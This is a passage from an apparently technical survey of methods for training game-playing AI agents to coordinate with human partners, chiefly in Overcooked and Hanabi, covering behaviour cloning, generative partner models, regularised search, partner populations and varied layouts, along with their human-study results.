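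It is less certain that the agent improved because the model imitated humans. Cloned models behave more erratically than self-play agents, so a partner trained with one sees more of the kitchen's possible situations, and this may explain the gain. Carroll and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely, because the population agent and the planners should also have coped with unfamiliar situations. But a population of three does not offer much variety. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained self-play agents on additional situations that an unknown partner might cause, and concluded that most coordination failures in Overcooked come from having seen too few situations. If so, much of the 2019 gain might have been possible without any recordings. More varied practice would not be enough in the corridor, where an agent can practise in every part and still not know which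 side people prefer.

### What a cloned player gets wrong

A dozen or so recordings is very little data, and researchers have kept using the same ones. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) still builds its proxies from the 2019 set, and its test proxy for Forced Coordination is based on three recordings.

A clone's mistakes also accumulate. If it has a 1% chance at each step of doing something no recorded player did, it has less than a 2% chance of finishing a 400-step game without doing so. The first such step can lead to a situation missing from the recordings, where the clone's next action is partly a guess and more likely to be wrong. Carroll and colleagues' clones sometimes walked into each other indefinitely, so the researchers added a rule that made a clone act at random after three steps in the same position.

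Reinforcement learning then exploits these faults. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) studied Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, and share a limited supply of hints. A perfect score is 25. A clone of human play, trained on about 235,000 online games, averaged 19.7 with a copy of itself. An agent trained by reinforcement learning to play with the clone averaged 23.2 with it, which the researchers took as a sign that the agent had learned the clone's quirks. With 56 human players of mixed ability, the agent averaged 16.7.

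The clone also has a fixed way of playing, while people learn, so an agent trained with it gets no practice at teaching a partner or making use of what the partner has learned.

Finally, a clone fitted to many people describes an average player who may not exist. Suppose that each person in the corridor has a firm habit, with 80% always keeping left and 20% always keeping right. The clone instead chooses anew at every meeting, keeping left 80% of the time. Over ten meetings with one person, an agent that always keeps left averages 8 points. An agent that keeps left once and then copies the person's side averages 0.8 + 9 = 9.8. An agent that practices only with the clone cannot learn to do this, because the clone's first choice gives no information about its next.

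According to *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021), clones of weak chess players can play better than the people they imitate, because individual mistakes average out. Clones fall short of strong players, apparently because a network that only predicts the next move doesn't plan ahead. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* compared clones' Overcooked games with the recorded human games and found that the clones did not cover the range of human play.

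### A model that generates many partners

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, replace the average player with a model that can produce many different ones. Their method, GAMMA, describes a partner's style with a list of 16 numbers, z. An encoder network reads a recorded game h and estimates z. A decoder network receives z and the game so far, and predicts the player's next action. The two train together to maximise

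$$\mathbb{E}_{h\in D}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid h)}\sum_t\log p(a_t\mid z,h_{<t})\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid h)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is behaviour cloning with the style as an extra input. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, to keep the encoder's estimates near a standard bell curve. The weight β sets how strongly it does so. After training, the developer can draw new values of z from the bell curve to get plausible partners, including some whose styles lie between those in the recordings.

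The agent trains by reinforcement learning, with a new partner drawn for each game. In the corridor, z would record which side the person keeps to, and the agent would have a reason to watch the first meeting and remember it.

GAMMA can learn from human recordings, from games between simulated agents, which cost far less, or from both. To combine them, the developer first trains the model on simulated play, then runs the few human recordings through the encoder and averages the resulting styles to get $\bar z$. The agent practises with partners drawn from around $\bar z$, where people's styles lie. The researchers also retrain the decoder on the human recordings.

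Liang and colleagues had 80 people play one-minute games with nine agents in Counter Circuit and in a harder version, Multi-strategy Counter. The harder version has both onions and tomatoes, and a wrong ingredient can ruin the soup. Three of the agents trained with simulated populations called FCP, CoMeDi and MEP, which vary their members in different ways.

| Practice partners | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
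|---|---|---|
| FCP population | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| GAMMA model of FCP | 57.9 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi population | 56.9 | 27.1 |
| GAMMA model of CoMeDi | 72.2 | 34.7 |
| MEP population | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| GAMMA model of MEP | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| Clone of human players | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| GAMMA model of human players | 59.7 | 77.5 |
| GAMMA model of MEP, shifted towards human players | 91.1 | 93.1 |

The combined method did best in both kitchens. It beat the strongest agent trained without GAMMA by about 20% in Counter Circuit and 9% in the harder kitchen, well below the 60% and 43% reported in the paper's text. The 9% gain could be due to chance (p = 0.43), and so could the gain from modelling the MEP population in Counter Circuit (p = 0.64). A generative model trained only on the few human recordings did no better than a plain clone in the harder kitchen. GAMMA also can't supply strategies that its training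 games lack. The CoMeDi population never learned to use tomatoes, so the partners modelled on it didn't either.

Players' comments suggest that the agents adapted. One participant began leaving onions on the counter to save trips and noticed the agent doing the same.

Later work keeps the generative model but changes how the agent uses it. In *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025), a second learner searches the model for partners the agent handles badly. The search is limited to styles the model can produce, so it finds partners who are difficult but don't sabotage the agent. The resulting agent cooperated better with new human players than agents trained with five earlier methods. Training with varied partners can hurt performance where roles are rigid. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*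 (2025) reports that in Forced Coordination, a plain best response to a simulated population beat both GAMMA and the paper's own adaptive method when all the partners were artificial.

Another approach is to improve the imitation itself. *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (2026) gives the imitator a modelled "inner speech" that a designer can use to steer its style. In Cramped Room, this imitator scored 152 with a human proxy, compared with 116 for an ordinary clone, but neither was tested with live players in this comparison.

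### Planning with a penalty for unusual play

A planner looks ahead, estimates the future score Q(a) of each possible action, and normally takes the highest. That can produce moves no person would understand. Carroll and colleagues mention Hanabi agents that learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable. Jacob and colleagues keep the planner near human habits by subtracting a penalty:

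$$\max_{\pi}\;\sum_a\pi(a)\,Q(a)-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\rho),\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\rho)=\sum_a\pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\hat\rho(a)}$$

Here $\hat\rho$ is a clone of human play in the agent's own seat. The divergence is zero when the agent acts exactly as the clone would, and it becomes large when the agent favours actions that the clone almost never takes. The number λ sets the price of departing from human play. If the values Q are fixed, the solution is

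$$\pi(a)\propto\hat\rho(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

The agent imitates people when λ is very large and takes the action with the highest estimated score when λ is near zero.

Suppose people give an ordinary hint 60% of the time and an odd one 0.1% of the time, a ratio of 600 to 1. The agent prefers the odd hint only if it is worth at least λ log 600 (about 6.4λ) more points. With λ = 0.1, that is 0.64 points. The penalty therefore blocks strange moves whose gain is tiny and may not be real, but still allows one that prevents a large loss.

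The same penalty can repair self-play. Let two corridor agents train together, each anchored to people who keep left 80% of the time. If the partner keeps left with probability p, left is worth p and right 1 − p, so the agents settle where

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\log\frac{0.8}{0.2}+\frac{2p-1}{\lambda}$$

With λ = 1, the only solution is about p = 0.9, so every training run ends up mostly on the human side. With λ = 0.1, a pair that starts on the right can stay there, because the reward for agreeing outweighs the penalty. *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy* (2026) finds a similar effect in small games with many equilibria, where the anchor policy determines which equilibrium self-play reaches. In simulated driving, *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports that anchored and unanchored agents became about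 equally effective, but only the anchored ones kept driving much as people do.

In chess, adding the regularised search to the strongest clone raised its accuracy in predicting players' moves from 53.2% to 54.3% and made it a much stronger player. In Diplomacy, a seven-player game of alliances and conquest, one setting of λ predicted human moves as well as imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much. Meta later built this kind of planning into Cicero, its Diplomacy agent that negotiates in writing. Jacob and colleagues' tests used recorded moves and other programs, so they did not show how well people could work with such an agent.

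Hu and colleagues tested that in Hanabi, using the penalty at three stages. First, planning with several values of λ gave them human models of different strengths. Second, a small penalty during reinforcement learning kept the best response from developing private signals. Third, the agent used the penalty when searching ahead during live games, mainly to avoid blunders in unfamiliar positions. Generating the games for the first stage alone took 500 graphics processors 42 hours.

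Each of the 56 testers played once with this agent, once with the plain best response to a clone, and once with a human expert, all under random usernames. They averaged 17.2 points with this agent, 16.7 with the plain best response, and 14.5 with the expert. The standard errors are 1.3 to 1.5 points, so even the lead over human experts is uncertain. Pairs of experts averaged 23.1, probably because they shared conventions from the same online community.

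In a second experiment, experts alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games. They averaged 22.2 points with the regularised agent and 21.2 with the plain one (p = 0.097), and 32% and 23% of their games, respectively, were perfect (p = 0.058). The regularised agent's advantage over the plain one was not statistically significant in either experiment, though it may well be better.

### Partners with human reaction times

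A clone reproduces human slowness and inattention only to the extent that the recordings contain them. In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) build such limits directly into simulated partners. They split the controls of Lunar Lander, a simple game of landing a spacecraft. The agent fires the main engine and its partner fires the side thrusters, so neither can land alone.

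Each simulated partner sees the game 80 to 110 milliseconds late on average. Its button presses take another 60 to 80 milliseconds to have an effect, and it then has to wait 120 to 150 before acting again. The delays vary from one press to the next, with occasional long lapses. The partner also notices a change in speed or tilt only when it exceeds a certain percentage of the last value noticed, for example 7 to 11% for speed, in line with experiments on human perception. Gradual changes go unnoticed until they add up to more than that percentage.

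The researchers trained 45 partners, each with its own limits, to fly the craft alone. They then froze the partners and trained the agent alongside a randomly chosen one in each game.

As a first check, 20 people flew the craft alone. They pressed the side thrusters 0.94 times a second, compared with 1.62 for the constrained partners and 6.12 for the unconstrained agents. The constrained partners were closer to people than the unconstrained agents were on 15 of 22 features of play. But they varied much less than people in how long they held the main engine, and they corrected a tilt in 131 milliseconds, compared with 286 for people. They were also idle less often than people, while the unconstrained agents nearly matched people on this measure.

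The agents trained with these partners then played with simulated partners from other training methods. They did about as well as agents from the two strongest rival methods when paired with partners that were new to both. They also scored higher with unfamiliar types of partner than with their own type, while the reverse was true of agents from those two methods. This contrast is less impressive than it looks, because the slow partners were the hardest for every agent. The researchers had planned a study with 100 human participants but had not yet run it.

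An agent can learn from human reaction times to allow for a late or clumsy partner, but reaction times don't determine arbitrary choices, such as which side of the corridor to take. A population of slow walkers would still split evenly between left and right, so reaction-time constraints can replace recordings of human play only where timing is the main difficulty.

### When recordings are worth their cost

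Recordings are most valuable when people share a habit that the rules of the game don't imply, and the first few recordings matter most. If the corridor's developer watches one person and has the agent copy that person's side, the agent's expected score rises from 0.5 to 0.68. Following the majority of five people gives about 0.77. An agent with a fixed side can't be expected to score above 0.8, however many people the developer watches.

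Liang and colleagues' results fit this pattern. They collected only 38 short recordings for Multi-strategy Counter, where partners have to agree on a recipe, and a plain clone of those players was a better practice partner than any of the three simulated populations. In Counter Circuit, the clone was worse than two of them. Once GAMMA had a good simulated population to learn from, adding human data raised the score by 10 points in Counter Circuit and by 5 in Multi-strategy Counter, the harder kitchen, though the 5-point gain could be due to chance. A developer whose agent fails mainly because it has seen too few situations should first try the cheaper methods that use no human data.

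The amount of work also depends on how often the game changes. Carroll and colleagues needed separate recordings and a separate agent for every kitchen, which would be hard to keep up in a game that adds maps each month. Games with an online following may already have large collections of recorded play, as Hanabi did, so gathering the data takes little work.

Live tests with people are still needed even when a proxy is built from more recordings. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) offers Hanabi proxies built from a large set of human games as test partners, but still treats direct play with people as the final check on them. A proxy is especially unreliable for judging an agent that trained with a similar one. In Counter Circuit, Liang and colleagues' combined method scored no better than an agent trained with a clone when each was tested with a proxy, but far higher when each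 was tested with people.

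## Training a teammate against many partners and many layouts

A developer doesn't need recordings of people to train an agent to notice what its partner is doing. Suppose half the people in the corridor keep left and half keep right, and the agent can wait one step to see which way its partner goes. If waiting loses 0.1 points, the agent scores 0.9 with everyone who sticks to a side. An agent that always keeps left scores 1.0 with its own copy but averages 0.5 with these people. Self-play never rewards waiting, because a copy with a fixed side is already predictable, and if both agents wait, neither sees which way the other will go.

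The usual remedy is a partner population, a varied set of trained policies $\rho_1,\dots,\rho_N$ with which a new agent practises. The agent maximises its average score over the set:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}J(\pi,\rho_i)$$

When partners are evenly split between keeping left and keeping right, an agent that waits for its partner to choose a side scores 0.9, while one that always takes the same side scores 0.5. Waiting remains better until more than 90% of partners keep to the same side. If 80% of people keep left, for example, waiting scores 0.9 in a single meeting and keeping left scores 0.8. But the agent learns to wait only if the population contains both kinds of partner, and waiting works only if the partner doesn't wait too.

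### Removing arbitrary conventions

One line of work changes self-play so that it stops producing arbitrary conventions. For example, two chefs might have to leave a kitchen by one of three doors, scoring only if they choose the same one. The two outer doors are mirror images worth 1 point each, while the middle door is worth 0.9. Self-play settles on an outer door, but which one varies between training runs.

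Other-play, which *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) introduced, trains an agent with a relabelled copy of itself:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\big[J(\pi,\phi(\pi))\big]$$

Here Φ is the set of symmetries, which are relabellings that leave the game unchanged, such as swapping the outer doors. Half the time, an agent that picks the left door is now paired with a copy that picks the right one, so its average reward is 0.5. The swap doesn't affect the middle door, which gives a reward of 0.9, so agents from every training run choose it. In the card game Hanabi, agents trained this way played better with unfamiliar programs and with people.

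Other-play requires the developer to supply the game's symmetries, and Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) point out in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* that finding them is computationally hard. Their alternative, which doesn't need symmetries, trains a series of agents at the same time, each learning to play with the one below it. It gave competitive results in Hanabi, including with a bot that imitates people. Other-play also treats left and right as interchangeable even where most people keep left, so it discards a human habit along with arbitrary conventions.

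*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) prevents private codes, such as the Hanabi hints that Carroll and colleagues mention, by changing what an agent infers from a hint. During training, the agent interprets the past as if its partner had been acting at random, though it expects competent play from then on. If c is a card the agent might hold and h is the hint, then

$$P(c\mid h)\;\propto\;P(h\mid c)\,P(c)$$

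Suppose one red card in five is playable now, and the partner hints that a card is red. A partner who hints at random is equally likely to point out any red card, so the chance that this one is playable stays at 20%. If the partner points out playable red cards four times as often as others, the chance rises to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.8), or 50%. An agent that assumes hints are random can't make the second inference, so no private code can develop.

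The result is a level-1 agent, which mostly plays cards whose colour and number it knows for certain. It uses up hints quickly, and Hanabi doesn't provide enough to win on their literal information alone. So the developer trains a level-2 agent that assumes its partner has been playing like level 1. Level-1 agents tend to give hints that are likely to reveal a playable card, so the level-2 agent can infer more from each hint. Further levels add more conventions, and two developers who follow the same steps should end up with similar ones.

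*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) calculates the exact probability that each play in Hanabi would fail, given the hints received and the cards in view. Players who share conventions succeed more often than this calculation predicts, and the difference measures how much the conventions help. On the conventions that people and off-belief agents both use, people did no better than level 2 of five levels. People also used conventions both earlier and later in the game than the agents did. A developer who wants an agent to play with people might therefore start at a low level, although two players can rely on conventions equally and still disagree about what a hint means.

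### A pool of frozen partners

Most researchers who work with Overcooked accept that training runs will form different conventions, and they make use of the variety. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), Strouse, McKee and colleagues at DeepMind did this with a method called fictitious co-play (FCP). They trained 32 self-play agents that differed only in their random starting networks, and saved each one untrained, halfway to its final score, and fully trained. They then froze all 96 policies and trained a new agent with them. The separate runs provide different conventions, and the saved versions provide different levels of skill without extra training. Because the partners can't change, the new agent has to do all the adapting.

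Training with unskilled partners helped most. With a human proxy, the FCP agent and its partner delivered 10.6 dishes a game, but only 4.7 if the agent had trained only with fully trained partners. With an untrained partner, they delivered 8.6 and 1.0. Varying the partners' network designs raised the human-proxy score from 4.7 to 7.0, but added nothing once the pool included partners from earlier stages of training.

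Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people play 20 one-minute games each with a mixture of agents. Teams with the FCP agent scored highest on average, and people preferred it to agents trained by self-play, in a population that learned together, or with a model that imitated human players. People stood still for much of each game, which an agent trained only with experts never encounters. In most kitchens, the FCP agent got around stationary players better than the other agents did. Where there were two pots, it used both about equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

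FCP's advantage over training with human data is less certain than the other results. The researchers had five recordings per kitchen and used half of that data for the test proxy, which left very little for training the agent's practice clone. In a later study by Liang and colleagues, an agent trained with a human clone did much better with people in both kitchens than one trained with an FCP population. Strouse and colleagues also warned that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large population, because their method doesn't ensure that the 32 runs find different strategies.

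### Making the partners differ

Maximum entropy population-based training, or MEP, pays the partners to be different. While the population trains, each member receives a bonus for actions that the population as a whole rarely takes:

$$r_t-\alpha\log\bar\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$$

Here $\bar\pi$ is the average policy of the population and α sets the size of the bonus. With α = 1, an agent gets a bonus of 0.69 for an action that half the population would take, and 3.0 for one that only 5% would take. But an agent can also get the bonus for differences that don't matter, such as pacing up and down while the soup cooks.

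CoMeDi, the method in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, asks whether two agents can work together. It trains the partners one after another. The n-th maximises

$$J(\pi_n,\pi_n)-\alpha\,J(\pi_n,\pi^{*})+\beta\,J_M(\pi_n,\pi^{*})$$

where π\* is the earlier partner with which it currently scores best. The first term rewards playing well with a copy, and the second rewards playing badly with π\*. On their own, these two terms encourage sabotage. An agent can learn a secret handshake, cooperate if its partner returns it, and otherwise ruin the game. The third term, mixed play, discourages this. Games begin with a stretch in which the partner is sometimes a copy and sometimes π\*, and the agent then has to score with its copy from wherever that stretch ended. It can no longer treat unfamiliar behaviour as a signal to stop trying.

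*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* measured how far the eight members of each population disagreed about what to do in the same situation, on a scale where zero means they all act alike. Average disagreement over the five classic kitchens was 0.43 for CoMeDi, 0.34 for MEP and 0.31 for FCP. MEP's populations still included some near-duplicates, such as two members that differed by only 0.005 in Forced Coordination. But a more varied population didn't always produce a better teammate. In both of Liang and colleagues' kitchens, people scored higher with an agent trained on MEP partners than with one trained on CoMeDi partners.

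A varied population also doesn't ensure that the agent pays attention to its partner, because the agent may find a compromise that works tolerably with everyone. PACE, from *Fast Peer Adaptation with Context-aware Exploration* (2024), rewards the agent for identifying which member of the population it is playing with. The bonus is roughly $\log q(i\mid h_t)$, where q is the probability that a second network assigns to the true partner i after seeing the game so far. In the corridor, q is one half before the partner moves and 1 afterwards, so the bonus rises from −0.69 to 0. This gives the agent a direct incentive to wait and watch its partner. But a newly met person is not a member of the population, so the agent can at best learn which member that person resembles.

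### Many kitchens instead of many partners

Like Carroll and colleagues' method, all these population methods train a separate agent for each kitchen. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, tried the reverse, using self-play with a single policy but changing the kitchen every game:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{m\sim\mathcal M}\big[J(\pi,\pi;m)\big]$$

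Here m is a layout drawn from a very large set, which is meant to make rote conventions useless. A rule like "go to the third square from the left" works in one kitchen but fails in most others. Getting out of the partner's way works nearly everywhere.

The first test was a small game in which two agents have to reach different target squares. Ordinary self-play agents learned rules such as "I go up, you go down", which failed when separately trained agents were paired. Agents trained with randomly placed targets scored 0.93 with unfamiliar partners on an arrangement they had never seen, close to the 0.955 of an ideal partner. They kept their advantage when they could see only nearby squares. With two kinds of valid target, their score fell to 0.40, which was above FCP's 0.25 but showed that they still had difficulty choosing between several good plans.

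For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens by placing pots, onions, plates and serving counters at random. They excluded the five classic kitchens from training, but the generator starts from their walls, so the agents had seen similar floor plans with the equipment in different places. On 100 newly generated kitchens, agents trained in a single kitchen with FCP or a rival method called E3T scored zero.

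Eighty people then played in Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. They scored significantly more with the agent trained on many kitchens than with the FCP agent, even though FCP had trained in the test kitchen. They scored highest with E3T, which had also trained there. E3T adds random actions to a self-play partner and has the agent predict the partner's actions. Yet people rated the many-kitchen agents more adaptive and less frustrating, and the basic version of these agents collided with people least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that giving way to a person with a poor plan can lower the score, which would explain both the scores and the ratings.

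Self-play is therefore a more promising way to train teammates than earlier work suggested, provided that the world varies enough. The agent also needs memory, without which it could not earn a positive score even in the target game.

Jha and colleagues also tried varying the partners by combining their layout generator with E3T's random partners, but cross-play scores in the classic kitchens fell from 131 to 28 points. They attributed the drop to the extra noise and thought a larger network and longer training might help.

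### Many kitchens and many partners

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity* reports a combination that worked, called Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP). In the first stage, several agents train separately by self-play, each on the full range of generated kitchens. The researchers save early, middle and late versions of six of these agents as a pool of 18 frozen partners. In the second stage, a new agent trains with partners from this pool, again across generated kitchens. Each agent in either stage trains for three billion steps.

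The new agent also has to predict what the game will look like one step later. A memory network condenses the game so far into a list of numbers $z_t$, which feeds both the agent's choice of action and the prediction. The complete objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{m,\rho}\big[J(\pi,\rho;m)\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(s_{t+1}\mid z_t,a_t)\big]$$

The first part is the average score over kitchens and partners. The second is a penalty for giving the true next state a low probability. Because the next state depends on the partner's move, an agent can't predict it well without anticipating the partner. The agent's score may be the same for many steps whatever its partner does, but the agent can learn from its prediction errors at every step. When the researchers removed the penalty, cross-play scores fell.

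A foraging game separates the effects of new partners from those of new layouts. Two agents on a grid score by both reaching the same goal, out of two, and staying there. Every method did well with familiar partners and goal positions. Plain self-play and FCP failed when the goals moved. Self-play across environments coped with new positions but lost points with new partners. When both changed, it earned about half as much as CECP. This corrects the more optimistic reading of Jha and colleagues' result. Varied layouts can't remove a convention that makes sense in every layout, such as always heading for the nearer goal or always following the partner.

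In the human study, 73 participants each played in either Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. After a tutorial, they played one 200-step game with each of six agents in random order: FCP, MEP, CoMeDi, PACE, cross-environment self-play and CECP. The agent for each game was drawn from eight separately trained versions, so the result did not depend on a single lucky training run. CECP earned a significantly higher average score than every other agent. Participants also rated it as the most adaptive, and as less frustrating and less likely to get in their way.

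The comparison gave the older population methods an advantage, because they had trained in the test kitchens and CECP had not. But it left out GAMMA and also E3T, the agent that outscored cross-environment self-play in 2025. The experiment therefore doesn't establish the claim that CECP is the best method available. One short game per agent also can't show whether people would keep doing better with CECP as they got used to it.

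Further measurements suggest that CECP adapts to its partner's skill. A simple classifier could identify from the agent's internal numbers $z_t$ whether its partner was an early, middle or late version, and its accuracy increased as the game went on. In games with people, the same classifier tended to label more experienced Overcooked players as late versions, though the match was loose. In one situation in Coordination Ring, the upper pot holds two onions and the right-hand pot holds one. With a skilled partner, the agent drops its onion in the nearer right-hand pot, apparently leaving the partner to finish that soup. With a beginner, it more often walks to the upper pot to make sure at least one soup gets cooked.

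CECP's partner pool was no more varied than FCP's by the disagreement measure, so the improvement probably came more from training with those partners in many kitchens, and from the prediction task, than from partner variety.

### Partners who adapt back

Frozen partners, like human clones, are limited in that they don't learn from the agent between games. In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) studied partners who do learn, in a kitchen with three possible salads. Each salad needs one ingredient from each chef's side, so the two chefs have to settle on the same recipe over several games in a row, without talking.

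If the person and the agent each wait to see which recipe the other picks, neither makes a salad. NestRL breaks this deadlock by training agents in levels. Level-0 agents follow hand-written policies, and each prefers a fixed recipe. Level-1 agents train with them and learn to wait, committing to a recipe after their partner did in 86% of games. A level-2 agent then trains with frozen level-1 partners, which will follow if it leads. It learned to lead, committing first in 80% of games, and when it did, its partner took up its recipe 84% of the time.

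Biswas and colleagues tried this order of training with six network designs. When paired with new level-1 partners, the agents succeeded in 35% to 63% of games if they had trained only with fixed partners, and in 68% to 92% if they had nested training. NestRL's own design reached 82%, behind three of the others, so the order of training mattered more than the network design. However, the test partners came from the same procedure as the training partners, which favours any agent trained that way.

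Pairs of adaptive agents trained together always succeeded with each other but succeeded only 19% of the time with partners from other runs, sometimes failing even when both partners had settled on the same salad. Biswas and colleagues offer a proof that nested training can't create private signals of this kind. They assume that the hand-written agents use no signals, and they define a signalling policy as one that works only with partners who share the signal. Much of the conclusion follows from that assumption and definition, although freezing each level does remove the obvious way for two learners to invent a code.

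In a study with 25 people, NestRL completed 80% of salads, compared with 52% for PACE (p = 0.024). Its success rate rose over the five games of a round, while PACE's stayed flat. People found NestRL more adaptive and felt less time pressure with it. PACE had trained only with fixed partners, so the study can't separate the effect of nested training from that of the network. It also doesn't show what happens with a person who wants to lead. NestRL has learned that its partners usually follow, so a stubborn person would find it bossy.

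### Two people and an agent

With a third player, an agent must fit in with how the other two already work together, and the number of possible arrangements multiplies. Sheng and Paleja (2026) argue in *Beyond Partner Diversity* that no population can cover them all. Their method, influence-based team steering, aims to move a team towards arrangements that have worked before.

The method first trains a pool of complete teams. An MEP-style bonus makes the teams differ, and a second bonus rewards an agent for actions that make a useful follow-up by a teammate more likely. For example, if putting an onion on the counter raises the estimated chance of such a follow-up in the next few steps from 20% to 70%, the agent earns 0.5. Rewarding handovers directly had worked poorly, because agents passed things back and forth without cooking.

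A second network then learns to recognise which team in the pool a stretch of play resembles. Let $p_t(m)$ be its probability for team m, and S(m) that team's score on a scale from 0 to 1. The current pattern of play has quality

$$Q(h_t)=\sum_m p_t(m)\,S(m)$$

and the final agent earns a bonus, in addition to the game's points, whenever Q rises over the next few steps. Suppose the pool holds two teams that score 0.9 and 0.3. If play resembles them equally, Q is 0.6. If it shifts until the better team has a probability of 80%, Q becomes 0.78 and the bonus is 0.18. The agent is thus paid for making its teammates' play look more like that of a good team, as judged by teams that never included a person.

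The study compared the steering agent with MEP and GAMMA agents in three kitchens. Ten people played alone with the agents, and twenty more played in pairs with an agent as the third chef. In Pipeline, where ingredients pass along a chain of chefs before anyone scores, people playing alone earned 251 points with the steering agent, 217 with MEP and 174 with GAMMA. In Forced Coordination, the pairs earned 479, 435 and 423 with the same agents, respectively. Of the twelve comparisons between the steering agent and another agent, these four showed statistically significant differences.

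The advantage appears mainly where the first reward is hard to reach, which fits Sheng and Paleja's explanation. But the study had only ten teams, and the game advanced only when every player had chosen a move, so nobody had to react quickly. People still trusted the agents less than they trusted their human teammates. In simulation, a simple hand-designed strategy beat all the learned agents in the three-player Pipeline.

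### Does Overcooked test coordination?

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity* counts more than 700 papers on coordination with new partners in Overcooked, almost all of which tested agents in kitchens where they had trained. Because so many methods have been compared on the same few small kitchens, they may work well in few others. The zero scores in generated kitchens support that suspicion.

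Gessler and colleagues criticized two kitchens in particular, Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages. Ten self-play agents scored almost the same there with one another as with their own copies, so those kitchens hardly test zero-shot coordination between such agents. In the other kitchens, the researchers let agents start training games from situations that had come up when different agents played together. The gap between self-play and cross-play scores then shrank from 61 points to 8 in Forced Coordination, from 104 to 44 in Counter Circuit, and from 118 to 71 in Coordination Ring.

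Gessler and colleagues therefore judged Overcooked unsuitable as a test of zero-shot coordination. Their results support this well for Forced Coordination but less well for Coordination Ring, where more than half the gap remained. The extra situations also came from games among the same agents that were later tested together, so the experiment is good for diagnosing the problem but overestimates what broader practice could achieve.

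In their replacement, OvercookedV2, each chef sees only nearby squares, and the required recipe changes. In some kitchens, only one chef can see the recipe and can press a button to show it to the other, at a loss of points. Other kitchens have no button, and the chefs must work out a signal from whether each delivery succeeds. In a third type, one chef has to show the other what to cook by starting to cook it. The chefs can lose points for wrong dishes, so scores can be negative.

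| Simple kitchen | Self-play agents with their own copies | Self-play, cross-play | Self-play with extra situations, cross-play | Other-play, cross-play | FCP, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button reveals the recipe | 154 | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| Signal agreed during play | 145 | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| Recipe shown by cooking | 172 | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |

Extra situations helped most when the partner's cooking already showed the recipe, and helped little when the chefs had to agree on a signal. FCP's low scores may be partly due to the small population that Gessler and colleagues used.

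Later researchers have mostly responded by changing the test, as NestRL did with its three salads and CECP did with its foraging game. CECP also provides evidence in defence of the classic kitchens. When its training partners stood in a corner of Coordination Ring with an onion, some preferred to go clockwise and others anticlockwise, which is a real convention, like the choice of side in the corridor.

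The classic kitchens are also useful in practice because they can reveal when an agent fails in a situation it has never met. People constantly create such situations, for example by leaving plates all over the counters, and Gessler and colleagues found that this alone could make the older agents stop working. A studio would want to know about that failure whether or not it counts as a failure of coordination. But the classic kitchens can't show whether an agent would take the hint when a person starts chopping the right vegetable. OvercookedV2 includes that kind of problem, though its published experiments paired agents only with other agents.

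## Learning from recorded and live human players

The agents described so far learned from a score that a programmer could define, such as soups served or flags captured. Often no such score exists. To score an agent when a player in a virtual house says "bring food to the table so that we can eat", a programmer would have to decide in advance what counts as food, which table the player meant and how close to it the food must be.

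When people have to supply an agent's goal, training methods differ mainly in how much of their time they need. Recordings take the least, because people play once and a developer can train any number of agents on the result. With feedback, people also watch and judge recorded play, including the agent's own, and must do so again when the agent's behaviour changes much. Live play during training takes the most time, since somebody must be at the keyboard whenever the agent practises. From 2020 to 2022, DeepMind worked with recordings and feedback in a simulated house and looked for ways to avoid live training.

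### Language games in the Playhouse

In *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, the Interactive Agents Group (2020) paired people in a virtual playroom with randomly placed toys and furniture. One person, the setter, received a prompt such as "Ask the other player to bring you one or more objects", looked round, and typed an instruction based on it for the other, the solver, to carry out. Using only 24 basic prompts kept the mix of skills balanced, while the setters' own wording produced 320,144 different instructions. In one game, a setter looking at a red toy aeroplane asked for the object next to the magenta table, but the solver found a blue keyboard by the same table and lifted that instead. The researchers counted this as a success, whereas a program checking for the aeroplane would not have.

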